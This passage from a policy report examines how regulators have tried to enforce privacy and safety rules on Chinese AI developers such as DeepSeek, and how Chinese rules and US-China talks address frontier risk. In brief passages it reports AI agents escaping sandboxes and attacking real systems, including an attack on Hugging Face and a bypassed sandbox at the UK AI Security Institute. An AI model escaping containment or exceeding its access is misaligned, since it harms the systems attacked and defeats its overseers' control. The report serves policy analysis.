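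In March the commission's chairman, Ko Hak-su, said DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply* (2025). On April 24 the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. It also found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company owned by ByteDance. DeepSeek told the commission that it had blocked the transfer of prompts from April 10, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*.

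Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days. DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted some of the commission's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

The commission had two advantages over the Garante. DeepSeek wanted to stay in the market, and it had people in the country who could negotiate for it. The commission also gave DeepSeek a clear way to restore its downloads, but the commission had to settle for partial compliance.

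### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to remove its app from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* (Matussek, 2025) reports that the company had no office in the EU and that Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China.

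Kamp turned to the app stores instead. On June 27 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Anyone can send such a notice. The platform must review it promptly but decides for itself whether to remove the content.

Both companies refused to block the app. The commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, says the office would file a complaint with the platforms and could then take the matter to an out-of-court dispute body. None of the three companies Kamp approached had done what she asked.

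Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether Apple and Google should be judging complicated privacy disputes at all. A non-binding notice could also make an app illegal in one EU country while it remains available in another. The objection would be stronger for a safety law, because Apple's staff can read a privacy policy but can't easily find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Google would also have to decide whether to remove a competitor's product. If legislators want app stores to block dangerous models, they should let the regulator issue a binding order after it has tested the model.

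### Bans on government use

Governments can also stop using a product without its developer's cooperation. In February 2025, Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices and Taiwan banned government departments from using it. Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the Czech Republic extended a ban to its whole public administration in July 2025, and also lists a Dutch ban for civil servants. BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* reports that at least 17 US states had some form of government ban by late 2025.

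The US Department of Homeland Security followed with a broader order on July 24, 2026, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, but did not publish it until October 20. The order bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they already use. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence.

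The civilian order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Government contractors must make reasonable inquiries and report, within three business days, any DeepSeek product they find, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

If an American company ran DeepSeek's weights on servers in Virginia and sold the result to the Department of Agriculture, the order would still require the department to remove the product, even though the department's data would never have to leave the United States. Homeland Security's other concerns, such as security flaws, might still apply. The order therefore partly regulates the model itself, but it depends on who made the model and includes no test that DeepSeek could pass.

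The order does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes. It also imposes no obligations on DeepSeek. Under the 2018 law, a company has 30 days to respond when officials recommend an order against it, and 60 days to appeal after receiving notice of one, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reported that DeepSeek did not immediately comment on the order.

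China's commerce ministry responded by demanding that Washington revoke the order and use the two countries' AI dialogue instead, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). A telecommunications analyst quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* argued that the order would raise costs for agencies and contractors without containing the spread of models that anyone can download. The second point is right, and because DeepSeek mostly gives its models away, losing the federal government as a customer costs it little.

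### From privacy to safety

DeepSeek agreed to fairly easy changes. It translated a policy, added warnings and stopped one transfer of data. It refused Berlin's demand, which would have meant moving German users' data out of China or finding legal safeguards that might not be possible under Chinese law. A developer in DeepSeek's position might therefore publish a safety framework to keep a foreign market, but it would be less likely to delay a release by several months. These are only a few cases involving one company, though, and Alibaba and Z.ai have more foreign business to protect.

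Blocking an app also protects privacy better than it protects safety. If a hospital in Milan runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server, its patients' data can stay in Italy, which removes the Garante's main worry. A safety regulator worries most about these private copies, which blocking the app does not affect.

Safety regulators may also have less time. South Korea's commission took about three months after DeepSeek's January launch to publish its findings. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights only 11 days after it began selling the model. A regulator that took as long as South Korea's would finish its investigation long after it could have stopped such a release.

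### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has since passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, with its own duty to appoint a local representative. The act took effect on January 22, 2026, and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users.

The Act's main safety duties start at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the same level as in the American laws. A covered developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The implementing rules also require the system to be among the most advanced and to pose a serious risk to people's lives, safety or basic rights, so these duties cover fewer models than the compute threshold alone would.

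The duty to appoint a representative has no compute threshold. It applies to an AI company with no address or office in South Korea that meets any one of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year

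A Chinese company could therefore need a representative without having any of the main safety duties. Tencent easily passes the first test. If it had no office in South Korea and offered an AI service there, it would need a representative even if its largest model had used only 10^25 FLOP. The representative would still have some work, because other duties in the Act don't depend on compute. For example, a company must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and meet extra requirements for systems used in areas such as health care and hiring.

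Moonshot might not be subject to either kind of duty. Kimi K3 was probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and the company may not meet any of the three criteria that would require it to appoint a representative, depending on its revenue and its number of Korean users.

The Korean news agency Yonhap reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Google met the AI Basic Act's tests for having to appoint a representative. The report shows which companies the government expected the Act to cover, but not which have appointed someone. Companies report their appointments to the ministry, so outsiders can't easily check them. DeepSeek appointed representatives in a privacy case in 2025, which is evidence that it is willing to appoint someone, but the AI Basic Act requires a separate appointment.

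The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), for failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users about generative AI, or disobeying the minister's order to stop or correct a violation. Alibaba takes in that much revenue about every five seconds. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before late January 2027.

If a developer breaks the safety duties, the minister must first order it to correct the problem, and the developer faces a fine only if it refuses. This suits a company that has misunderstood the law but does little to deter one that has decided to ignore it.

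The representative is the more useful part of the law. If a representative breaks the Act while carrying out its duties, the law holds the developer responsible, so the developer can't blame a local agent for a missing report. The ministry also has someone in the country to contact when an incident occurs. But a company that leaves South Korea would lose only its Korean customers, and copies of its open-weight models would remain.

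### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Larger fines don't help if the regulator can't collect them. Clearview AI, a company in New York, gathered billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold the police a tool for searching them. European privacy authorities found that it had broken the law and fined it repeatedly:

| Authority | Year | Amount | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
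| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | No known payment |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million for continuing | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million | Still in dispute before a tribunal |

The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million, excluding the extra Dutch penalty. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said Clearview had ignored the EU authorities' decisions, and asked Austrian prosecutors to open a criminal case against the company and its managers.

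Clearview did appeal in Britain. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023, ruling that British privacy law didn't cover the case because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025, more than three years after the regulator imposed the fine, a higher tribunal disagreed and sent the case back.

The EU authorities had a different problem, which was collecting their fines. They had asserted their power over Clearview, but it had no offices or bank accounts in Europe. American courts traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines, and a European authority could not expect more help from a Chinese court.

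Clearview behaved differently in the United States, where courts could reach it. It settled a class action by offering the claimants a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the time. In a separate case, it agreed to stop selling its database to most private American companies.

A Chinese lab that only posts weights would be in much the same position in Europe as Clearview. The Commission could fine the lab, but it would have to wait to collect the money until the lab acquired assets in Europe to seize. The AI Act's €15 million limit on fines for smaller companies is also lower than the fine each of the four EU countries imposed on Clearview.

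An unpaid fine still makes it riskier for a company to open a European office or buy a European company. Z.ai would probably have to tell its shareholders about a large fine, which could worry foreign customers too. Personal liability might work better against managers who travel. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was looking into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, though that would probably require proof that they knew of the violations and could have stopped them.

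### The Entity List

The US government can put pressure on a foreign company by restricting what other companies sell to it, mainly through the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the list, and the department is likely to refuse. The duty to comply falls on the supplier, which usually has offices and assets that the government can reach.

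The department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, in January 2025, saying the company's AI research helped modernise China's military. Z.ai still kept growing, releasing more models, going public in Hong Kong a year later, and using Chinese chips for its new data centre.

The listing may still have slowed Z.ai down, since Chinese chips are generally worse for training and the company might otherwise have bought better ones. But it gave Z.ai no reason to test GLM-5.3 for dangerous abilities or publish a safety framework. It also didn't ban Americans from using Z.ai's models, because the list mainly controls exports to the companies on it.

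DeepSeek is not on the list. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding it the year before, but the Commerce Department had not published the decision because officials wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The department had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

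If the list is meant to replace safety rules, it has a serious weakness, because the officials who decide whether to act also have to consider tariffs, rare earths and the next summit. A safety agency might find a Chinese model dangerous and then wait a year because another part of the government is negotiating over minerals.

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies has a similar limitation. The June 2026 edition, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), includes Alibaba and Baidu, citing their links to two Chinese government bodies, the industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies. The entries don't mention what either company's models can do. Either company could release a much safer or much more dangerous model next year without changing the grounds for its listing.

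### The chip bills

The three bills before Congress that Dario Amodei supports would restrict China's access to chips in different ways:

| Bill | Main effect | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Presses allied countries to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China | Equipment makers and allied governments |
| AI Overwatch Act | Lets Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, as it can with arms sales | Chip exporters |
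| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad | Chip makers and exporters |

Like the FRONTIER Act, all three will lapse in January unless Congress passes them, separately or as part of another bill. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast *80,000 Hours*, thinks the new Congress probably has majorities in both parties for stronger export controls and action against chip smuggling. Lawmakers could also attach such measures to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto.

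None of the three would require a Chinese developer to test a model. They would make the next model later or weaker by limiting the computing power available to train it. Better algorithms can make up for some of that. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a lab with half as many chips would catch up with its former position in:

log 2 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.39 years, or a little under five months

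A lab with a tenth of the chips would need about 15 months. This assumes a chip shortage wouldn't slow research on algorithms. It probably would, since researchers need chips for experiments, so the real delay could be longer.

A delay of five or 15 months can be valuable if governments use it to fix software flaws or prepare for biological attacks. But when the lab releases its model, regulators will know no more about it than they would have without the delay. A testing requirement might delay the lab by only a few weeks, but someone would find out before release whether the model could carry out an attack, and the lab could then add safeguards or keep the weights private.

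Chip controls also conflict with compute thresholds. The better the controls work, the longer Chinese labs will stay below 10^26 FLOP and outside American and Korean safety rules, even as distillation and better methods keep improving the labs' models. A government that relies on chip controls has a particularly good reason to use a lower threshold or a capability test.

The Chip Security Act could help a safety regulator more than the other two bills. Chip location records could reveal a large cluster that a Chinese lab was using in, say, Malaysia, and a regulator could then compare its size with the training compute the lab reported. Offshore use is a realistic concern, since Reuters says that a senior State Department official accused DeepSeek of trying to get restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The method would not work for Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre.

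### Choosing where to apply pressure

A regulator can try to influence a foreign developer at five main points:

| Who faces the pressure | Example | Result | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Garante's order; fines on Clearview | DeepSeek denied that the law applied; Clearview did not pay | Force a company with no local assets to act |
| Its local representative | DeepSeek in South Korea | New privacy policy and an end to one data transfer | Help if the company won't appoint one |
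| App stores | Berlin's notice to Apple and Google | Both refused | Remove the website or downloaded weights |
| Buyers | US order to federal agencies | Agencies must remove DeepSeek | Stop private use |
| Chip suppliers | Entity List and Z.ai | Z.ai kept growing | Reveal what a model can do |

Cloud companies that host the models are another possible point of pressure, and no authority in these cases used it.

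The representative did the most to change DeepSeek's behaviour, but only because the company wanted to keep its downloads in South Korea. The duty to appoint one therefore needs a market penalty. A law could require app stores and cloud companies to stop offering a covered model if its developer has no representative. Apple and Google would only have to check a public register, which is much easier than judging whether a data transfer is lawful. A developer that gives its weights away and wants no customers would still escape the penalty.

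The government could also use its purchasing to encourage safety testing, not just to exclude named companies. Federal agencies could be allowed to buy products based on any open-weight model if the developer had published its safety tests and an independent laboratory had confirmed them. DeepSeek and the contractors that build on its models would then have something to gain from testing. The same rule would apply to Amazon's Ergo. The government could address privacy directly by keeping a separate ban on sending its data to China.

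Export licences could work in a similar way. The Commerce Department could approve a chip sale on condition that the buyer allowed outside tests of the models it trained with the chips. Both sides would have to concede a lot, and a lab could agree, receive the chips and then refuse the tests. Delivering the chips in stages would reduce that risk. But many supporters of the controls would probably oppose such a deal, because they want China to have fewer chips even if its labs test every model.

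### What a regulator loses with a ban

The Korean commission learned where DeepSeek was sending prompts because the company was answering its questions. If the commission had permanently banned the app in February 2025, DeepSeek would have had much less reason to cooperate in April. For a safety regulator, the information at stake would include pre-release test results, the amount of compute, incident records, and plans for the next model. The developer may be the only source for most of these.

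Open weights partly make up for the loss, because a regulator can test them without the developer's help, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it can do so only after release, and a closed model such as Qwen4-Max would be harder to test even then.

The American order could make it harder for the government itself to test DeepSeek's models. The order tells civilian agencies to take DeepSeek products off their systems, and CAISI is part of one such agency, the Commerce Department. Read literally, the order could cover a copy of a DeepSeek model that CAISI runs to look for dangerous abilities. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that agencies can request exceptions, but only within 60 days of the order. That period ended around September 22, four weeks before the order's publication. CAISI may well have an exception, or officials may not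 think the order applies to research, but the order should have exempted safety testing explicitly.

A wider ban covering private companies would also end the government's chance of getting incident reports from American cloud companies that host DeepSeek's models. That loss may be worth accepting for a model that gives real help with biological weapons, because even a modest obstacle could stop some attackers. The ban makes less sense for a model no more dangerous than the American models already on sale.

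The Homeland Security secretary must review the order within a year and every year after. DeepSeek can't do much to prepare for the review, because moving its servers or fixing its app would address only some of the government's concerns, and officials have published no standard for lifting the ban. South Korea's commission told DeepSeek what it wanted changed and got at least some of it within ten weeks.

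## China's rules for its own developers

Beijing can enforce its rules against DeepSeek, as the Garante and the Berlin commissioner could not, because the company's offices, staff and bank accounts are in China. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished its rules on generative AI. Those rules apply to any company that offers a service to the public in China, regardless of its compute, revenue or spending. They therefore cover far more developers than California's law does, but they mostly regulate what a chatbot tells its users.

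### What the binding rules cover

| Rule | In force | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | March 2022; extended to synthetic media in January 2023 | A public online service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | File the algorithm's type, use and a self-assessment with the CAC |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Offering generative AI to the public in China | Lawful training data and content controls; a security assessment if the service could sway opinion |
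| Content labelling | September 2025 | An online service that generates or spreads AI content | Visible labels and hidden metadata |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | January 2026 | Running a network in China | Protect the network and report incidents |

The security assessment is the closest thing in these rules to a test before release. In 2024 TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published requirements for it. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, such as subversive content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses everything.

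A model could meet all these requirements and still be good at breaking into computers. TC260 turned its requirements into national standards in 2025, and the final versions still dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Concordia AI is a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore.

The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. If a lab in Hangzhou lost control of its agents during an internal test, as OpenAI did, the Measures would not apply to the test. They also would not apply to a model sold only abroad, or to a lab that posted its weights on an American website and ran no chatbot in China. DeepSeek and Moonshot have to file because they run public chatbots in China, but their filings concern the chatbots.

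The Cybersecurity Law would apply to the Hangzhou lab because it runs a network. CAC measures in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. However, the measures define seriousness mainly by damage to systems or data, so an agent that escaped its sandbox and harmed nobody would probably not qualify, and SB 53 has much the same gap.

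The 2026 amendments added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article promises state support for research, computing power and training data, and encourages the use of AI in network defence. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds no new legal requirement in it. The amendments' other changes have more effect. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the maximum fine for failing to protect a network rose to 10 million yuan (about $1.43 million) for operators of critical infrastructure and 2 million yuan ($286,000) for others.

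The amended law also covers any foreign conduct that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas the earlier version covered only foreign attacks on the country's critical infrastructure. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Shenzhen instead of Hugging Face, China could have held OpenAI responsible and, if the consequences were grave, frozen its assets there. OpenAI presumably has few assets in China, so Chinese officials would have had the same trouble that European regulators had with Clearview.

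### Loss of control in Chinese policy

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since September 2024, when TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. The framework does not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second edition in 2025 added a scenario in which a system's intelligence suddenly leaps, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance, CNA reports. TC260 published a third edition in September 2026.

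The framework has no legal force. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats it as useful evidence of how Chinese policymakers see the risks and as a possible preview of technical standards. That preview matters because China's national standards can affect companies whether they are recommended or mandatory. Companies are formally free to ignore a recommended standard, but regulators often use one to judge whether a company has met a vaguer legal duty. A mandatory standard binds everyone who makes the product.

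China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. The drafting follows a policy that the CAC and two other government bodies issued in May 2026, which names "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents and tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. Such policy documents direct officials and industry but normally carry no fines of their own.

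The standard could still be narrow. A TC260 report on agents concentrated on data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between agents, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The TC260 report also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that runs many of the country's AI tests, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

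Officials sounded more worried after the Hugging Face attack. On September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration of China called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. In August, researchers had reported a similar but smaller incident with a Chinese model, saying that Kimi K3 had bypassed a sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute.

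On November 3 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, announced that the agency was speeding up work on laws covering AI models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý* ("China plans to issue a set of standards on managing AI") reports that Wang also wanted developers to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. A law that applied from development onward would close the gap for internal use. The agency also promised transition periods and industry sandboxes in which companies can make mistakes. It has not published a threshold for coverage.

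As of early December 2026, no general Chinese rule in force requires a developer to test a model for catastrophic risks before training or releasing it.

### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed AI Safety Commitments organised by an industry alliance with close ties to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and study frontier risks. Unlike the Seoul commitments that Zhipu had signed seven months earlier, these included no promise to name a level of risk at which a company would stop.

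No Chinese signatory is known to have published a framework as detailed as those of the leading American labs, and a promise to run tests is hard to check if the results stay private. CAICT offers outside tests, but registration is voluntary, so a company worried about its results can stay out. It invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, which cover subjects such as coding models and agents, and planned to publicise the results and issue certificates (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026)).

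Chinese developers showed some signs of change in the autumn. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and steps by Moonshot to restrict the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. A staged release leaves time to find problems before the weights are public.

Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance rather than as research of their own, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which draws on conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. If that is right, a legal duty to test would change their behaviour more than another pledge. Some interviewees also blamed American chip controls for undermining safety work. That is plausible for a lab that has to choose between testing one model and training the next, though testing takes far less compute.

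### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export freely, 23 of them related to AI. A company would need a licence to export the unpublished weights, source code or architecture of a large model that meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets them out:

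- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on a public ranking of performance, usage, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure

The Chinese rule therefore uses California's compute threshold, which would currently cover no Chinese models. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter test covers more models, including Kimi K3, which qualifies easily despite its modest compute total because the test also counts inactive parameters. Only four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters by October. A lab could avoid the test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but a good enough model would still qualify through the rankings.

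American and European legislators could borrow this design, which is harder to escape than the FRONTIER Act's tiers because meeting any one test is enough. The ranking test is too loose to copy as it stands, because the draft names no ranking body and a popular but weak model could qualify on usage alone.

The draft also includes something close to a test for loss of control. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, it would ban the export of AI systems with high success rates at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes or copying themselves. The rule would apply only to exports, so it would not stop a Chinese company from building such a system and using it in China, or require the company to tell anyone.

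The commerce ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)). According to ChinaTalk, the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property. Both motives can be real, but protecting intellectual property better explains why the draft covers training efficiency and chip design.

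For a foreign inspector, the effect would depend on what has to leave China:

| What the inspector wants | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights the developer has already published | Free to use |
| Answers from a model on servers in China | Probably free, since no weights cross the border |
| Unpublished weights of a covered model | Licence needed |
| Source code or architecture of a covered model | Licence needed |
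| An unpublished model with strong hacking or self-copying abilities | Banned |

The last row matters most for safety because it covers the models an outside tester would most want to see. If the European Commission demanded such a model's source code, the developer could face a European fine for refusing and a Chinese penalty for complying.

Licensing delays are also a problem. China's existing technology export regulations give officials 30 working days to decide on an application and another 15 to issue the licence once there is a contract. That is about nine weeks, far longer than the 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights. The ministries propose faster, automatic licences for open-source AI, and they could easily add one for safety tests by a foreign government. An inspector could also run the tests in China, if the developer and the government agreed.

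Chinese developers might need approval to publish weights. The interim system, in force since the day of the announcement, requires companies to register exports before they happen, and its form covers exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk suggests this may refer to open-sourcing. If so, the commerce ministry would learn of a release in advance, and under the final rules it might be able to stop one. It could do so because the model is dangerous or to keep a good model from competitors, and foreigners might not be able to tell which reason applied.

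### Three ways to connect national rules

Each government has the most power over companies at home, so the simplest arrangement is parallel rules, with each government covering its own companies. The United States would require OpenAI to test whether its models can help people make biological weapons, China would require the same of Moonshot, and neither would inspect the other's companies. Each government would need to know that the other had such a law and enforced it.

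Outsiders can already test some Chinese models. If China required developers to publish test results, CAISI could download the next Kimi model and repeat the tests. A few honest results would build some trust, and a false one would be embarrassing. The arrangement can also work despite a fair amount of cheating. If ordinary safety rules cost a large developer only 1% or 2% of its budget, as Scott Alexander estimated, a country gains little by not enforcing them. Rules that delay a model by months would need much stronger checks.

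**Mutual recognition** goes further, because one regulator accepts the other's supervision in place of its own. The European Commission might accept a Chinese assessment of Qwen4-Max instead of asking Alibaba for another. The Commission would then have to judge the Chinese assessor as well as the model, including whether the assessor could give a national champion a failing result. It would have little to recognise at present, because China's compulsory assessment mostly covers content.

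A narrower version would cover only test results. Zhou Bowen, head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called in March 2026 for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluations, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Two institutes could separately test the same open-weight model and compare results, without sharing secrets or visiting a data centre. This would show which tests both sides trusted before either relied on the other's results for a closed model.

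A dispute over company audits shows what it can take for a foreign regulator to get fuller access in China. American law requires a US regulator to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on American exchanges, and for more than a decade China refused full inspections. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from the exchanges. The two sides reached an agreement in August 2022, American inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the regulator announced that it had complete access for the first time. China gave way when its companies had a lot to lose. Similar pressure may work less well on AI, because many Chinese labs have less to lose abroad and model weights are more sensitive than audit papers.

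A **treaty** would set common duties, such as testing every model above a threshold or reporting every escape. Its rules would be the clearest but also the hardest to check, because each side would worry that the other had not declared everything.

| Claim to verify | What outsiders can do now | How much it proves |
|---|---|---|
| A published model lacks a dangerous ability | Download and test it | A fair amount, though later training can add abilities |
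| A closed model refuses dangerous requests | Test it through ordinary paid access | Less, since the developer can change the model or treat testers differently |
| A training run stayed below a threshold | Count published parameters; study chip sales and power use | Little |
| A lab has no dangerous model in internal use | Rely on whistleblowers and intelligence | Very little |
| A lab protects its weights from theft | Read its policy | Almost nothing |

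Power use shows why compute is so hard to check from a distance. Suppose each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would draw:

32,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 45 megawatts

Satellites can find a building of that size, but they can't show whether it is being used to train a model or serve customers. The 5,400 chips that might do the same job a year later would draw less than 8 megawatts and could fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre.

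Better tools might make it possible to prove what a chip or a sealed device had computed without revealing the model. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that governments that distrust each other could make agreements. Until such tools are ready, a treaty that limited secret training would depend on inspectors or trust, and the United States and China have few such inspectors and little trust in each other. A treaty that covered only published models and incident reports could start much sooner.

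### Talks between governments in 2026

The United States and China discussed an official AI dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and formalised it when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. In almost identical statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

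The planned US-China incident channel needs domestic reporting rules that neither country fully has, because without them officials could pass on only what companies chose to tell them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. One likely trigger, he says, would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. US federal law does not require such reports, and will not unless Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act. China's reporting rules cover damage to networks more clearly than escapes by AI agents.

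Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, and on November 20 Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). The leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

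Wider efforts have produced even fewer binding commitments. Al Jazeera reported that on November 23 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight. His call creates no duties, and a year is very short for a treaty. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The signatories promised outside tests "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. Google, Meta and the two governments that matter most for this subject, the United States and China, did not sign.

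In July, 29 countries became founding members of China's own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. It aims mainly to help developing countries gain access to AI (Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*). Its founding agreement lists reducing AI risks among four purposes. That could give China a place to promote its own safety standards, but the stated purposes impose no duties on developers.

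### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials want to help write the rules and object to rules that would hold China back. When American AI executives proposed a slowdown in September, the state newspaper China Daily called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and argued that a safety framework without China is "not quite global". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering" and "vicious competition". Yet in November Wang Ruomeng described AI safety as a problem no country could solve alone, and asked governments to share information about vulnerabilities and respond to risks together.

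China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, worries about American models much as Washington worries about Kimi and DeepSeek. In September he wrote that models such as Claude Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. An extraterritorial Chinese law covering OpenAI and Anthropic would follow naturally from that view. Those companies would have as little reason to give the CAC access to their servers as Moonshot has to give the Commerce Department access to its own.

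Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University criticise Amodei's June proposals in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Like David Sacks, they argue that the rules would burden smaller developers, and they add that Anthropic already carries out the kind of tests proposed. The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework weaken the objection about smaller developers. Their stronger objection is that the coalition of democracies Amodei wants to lead AI governance would ask Chinese developers to accept safety rules from governments that are also trying to cut off their supply of chips.

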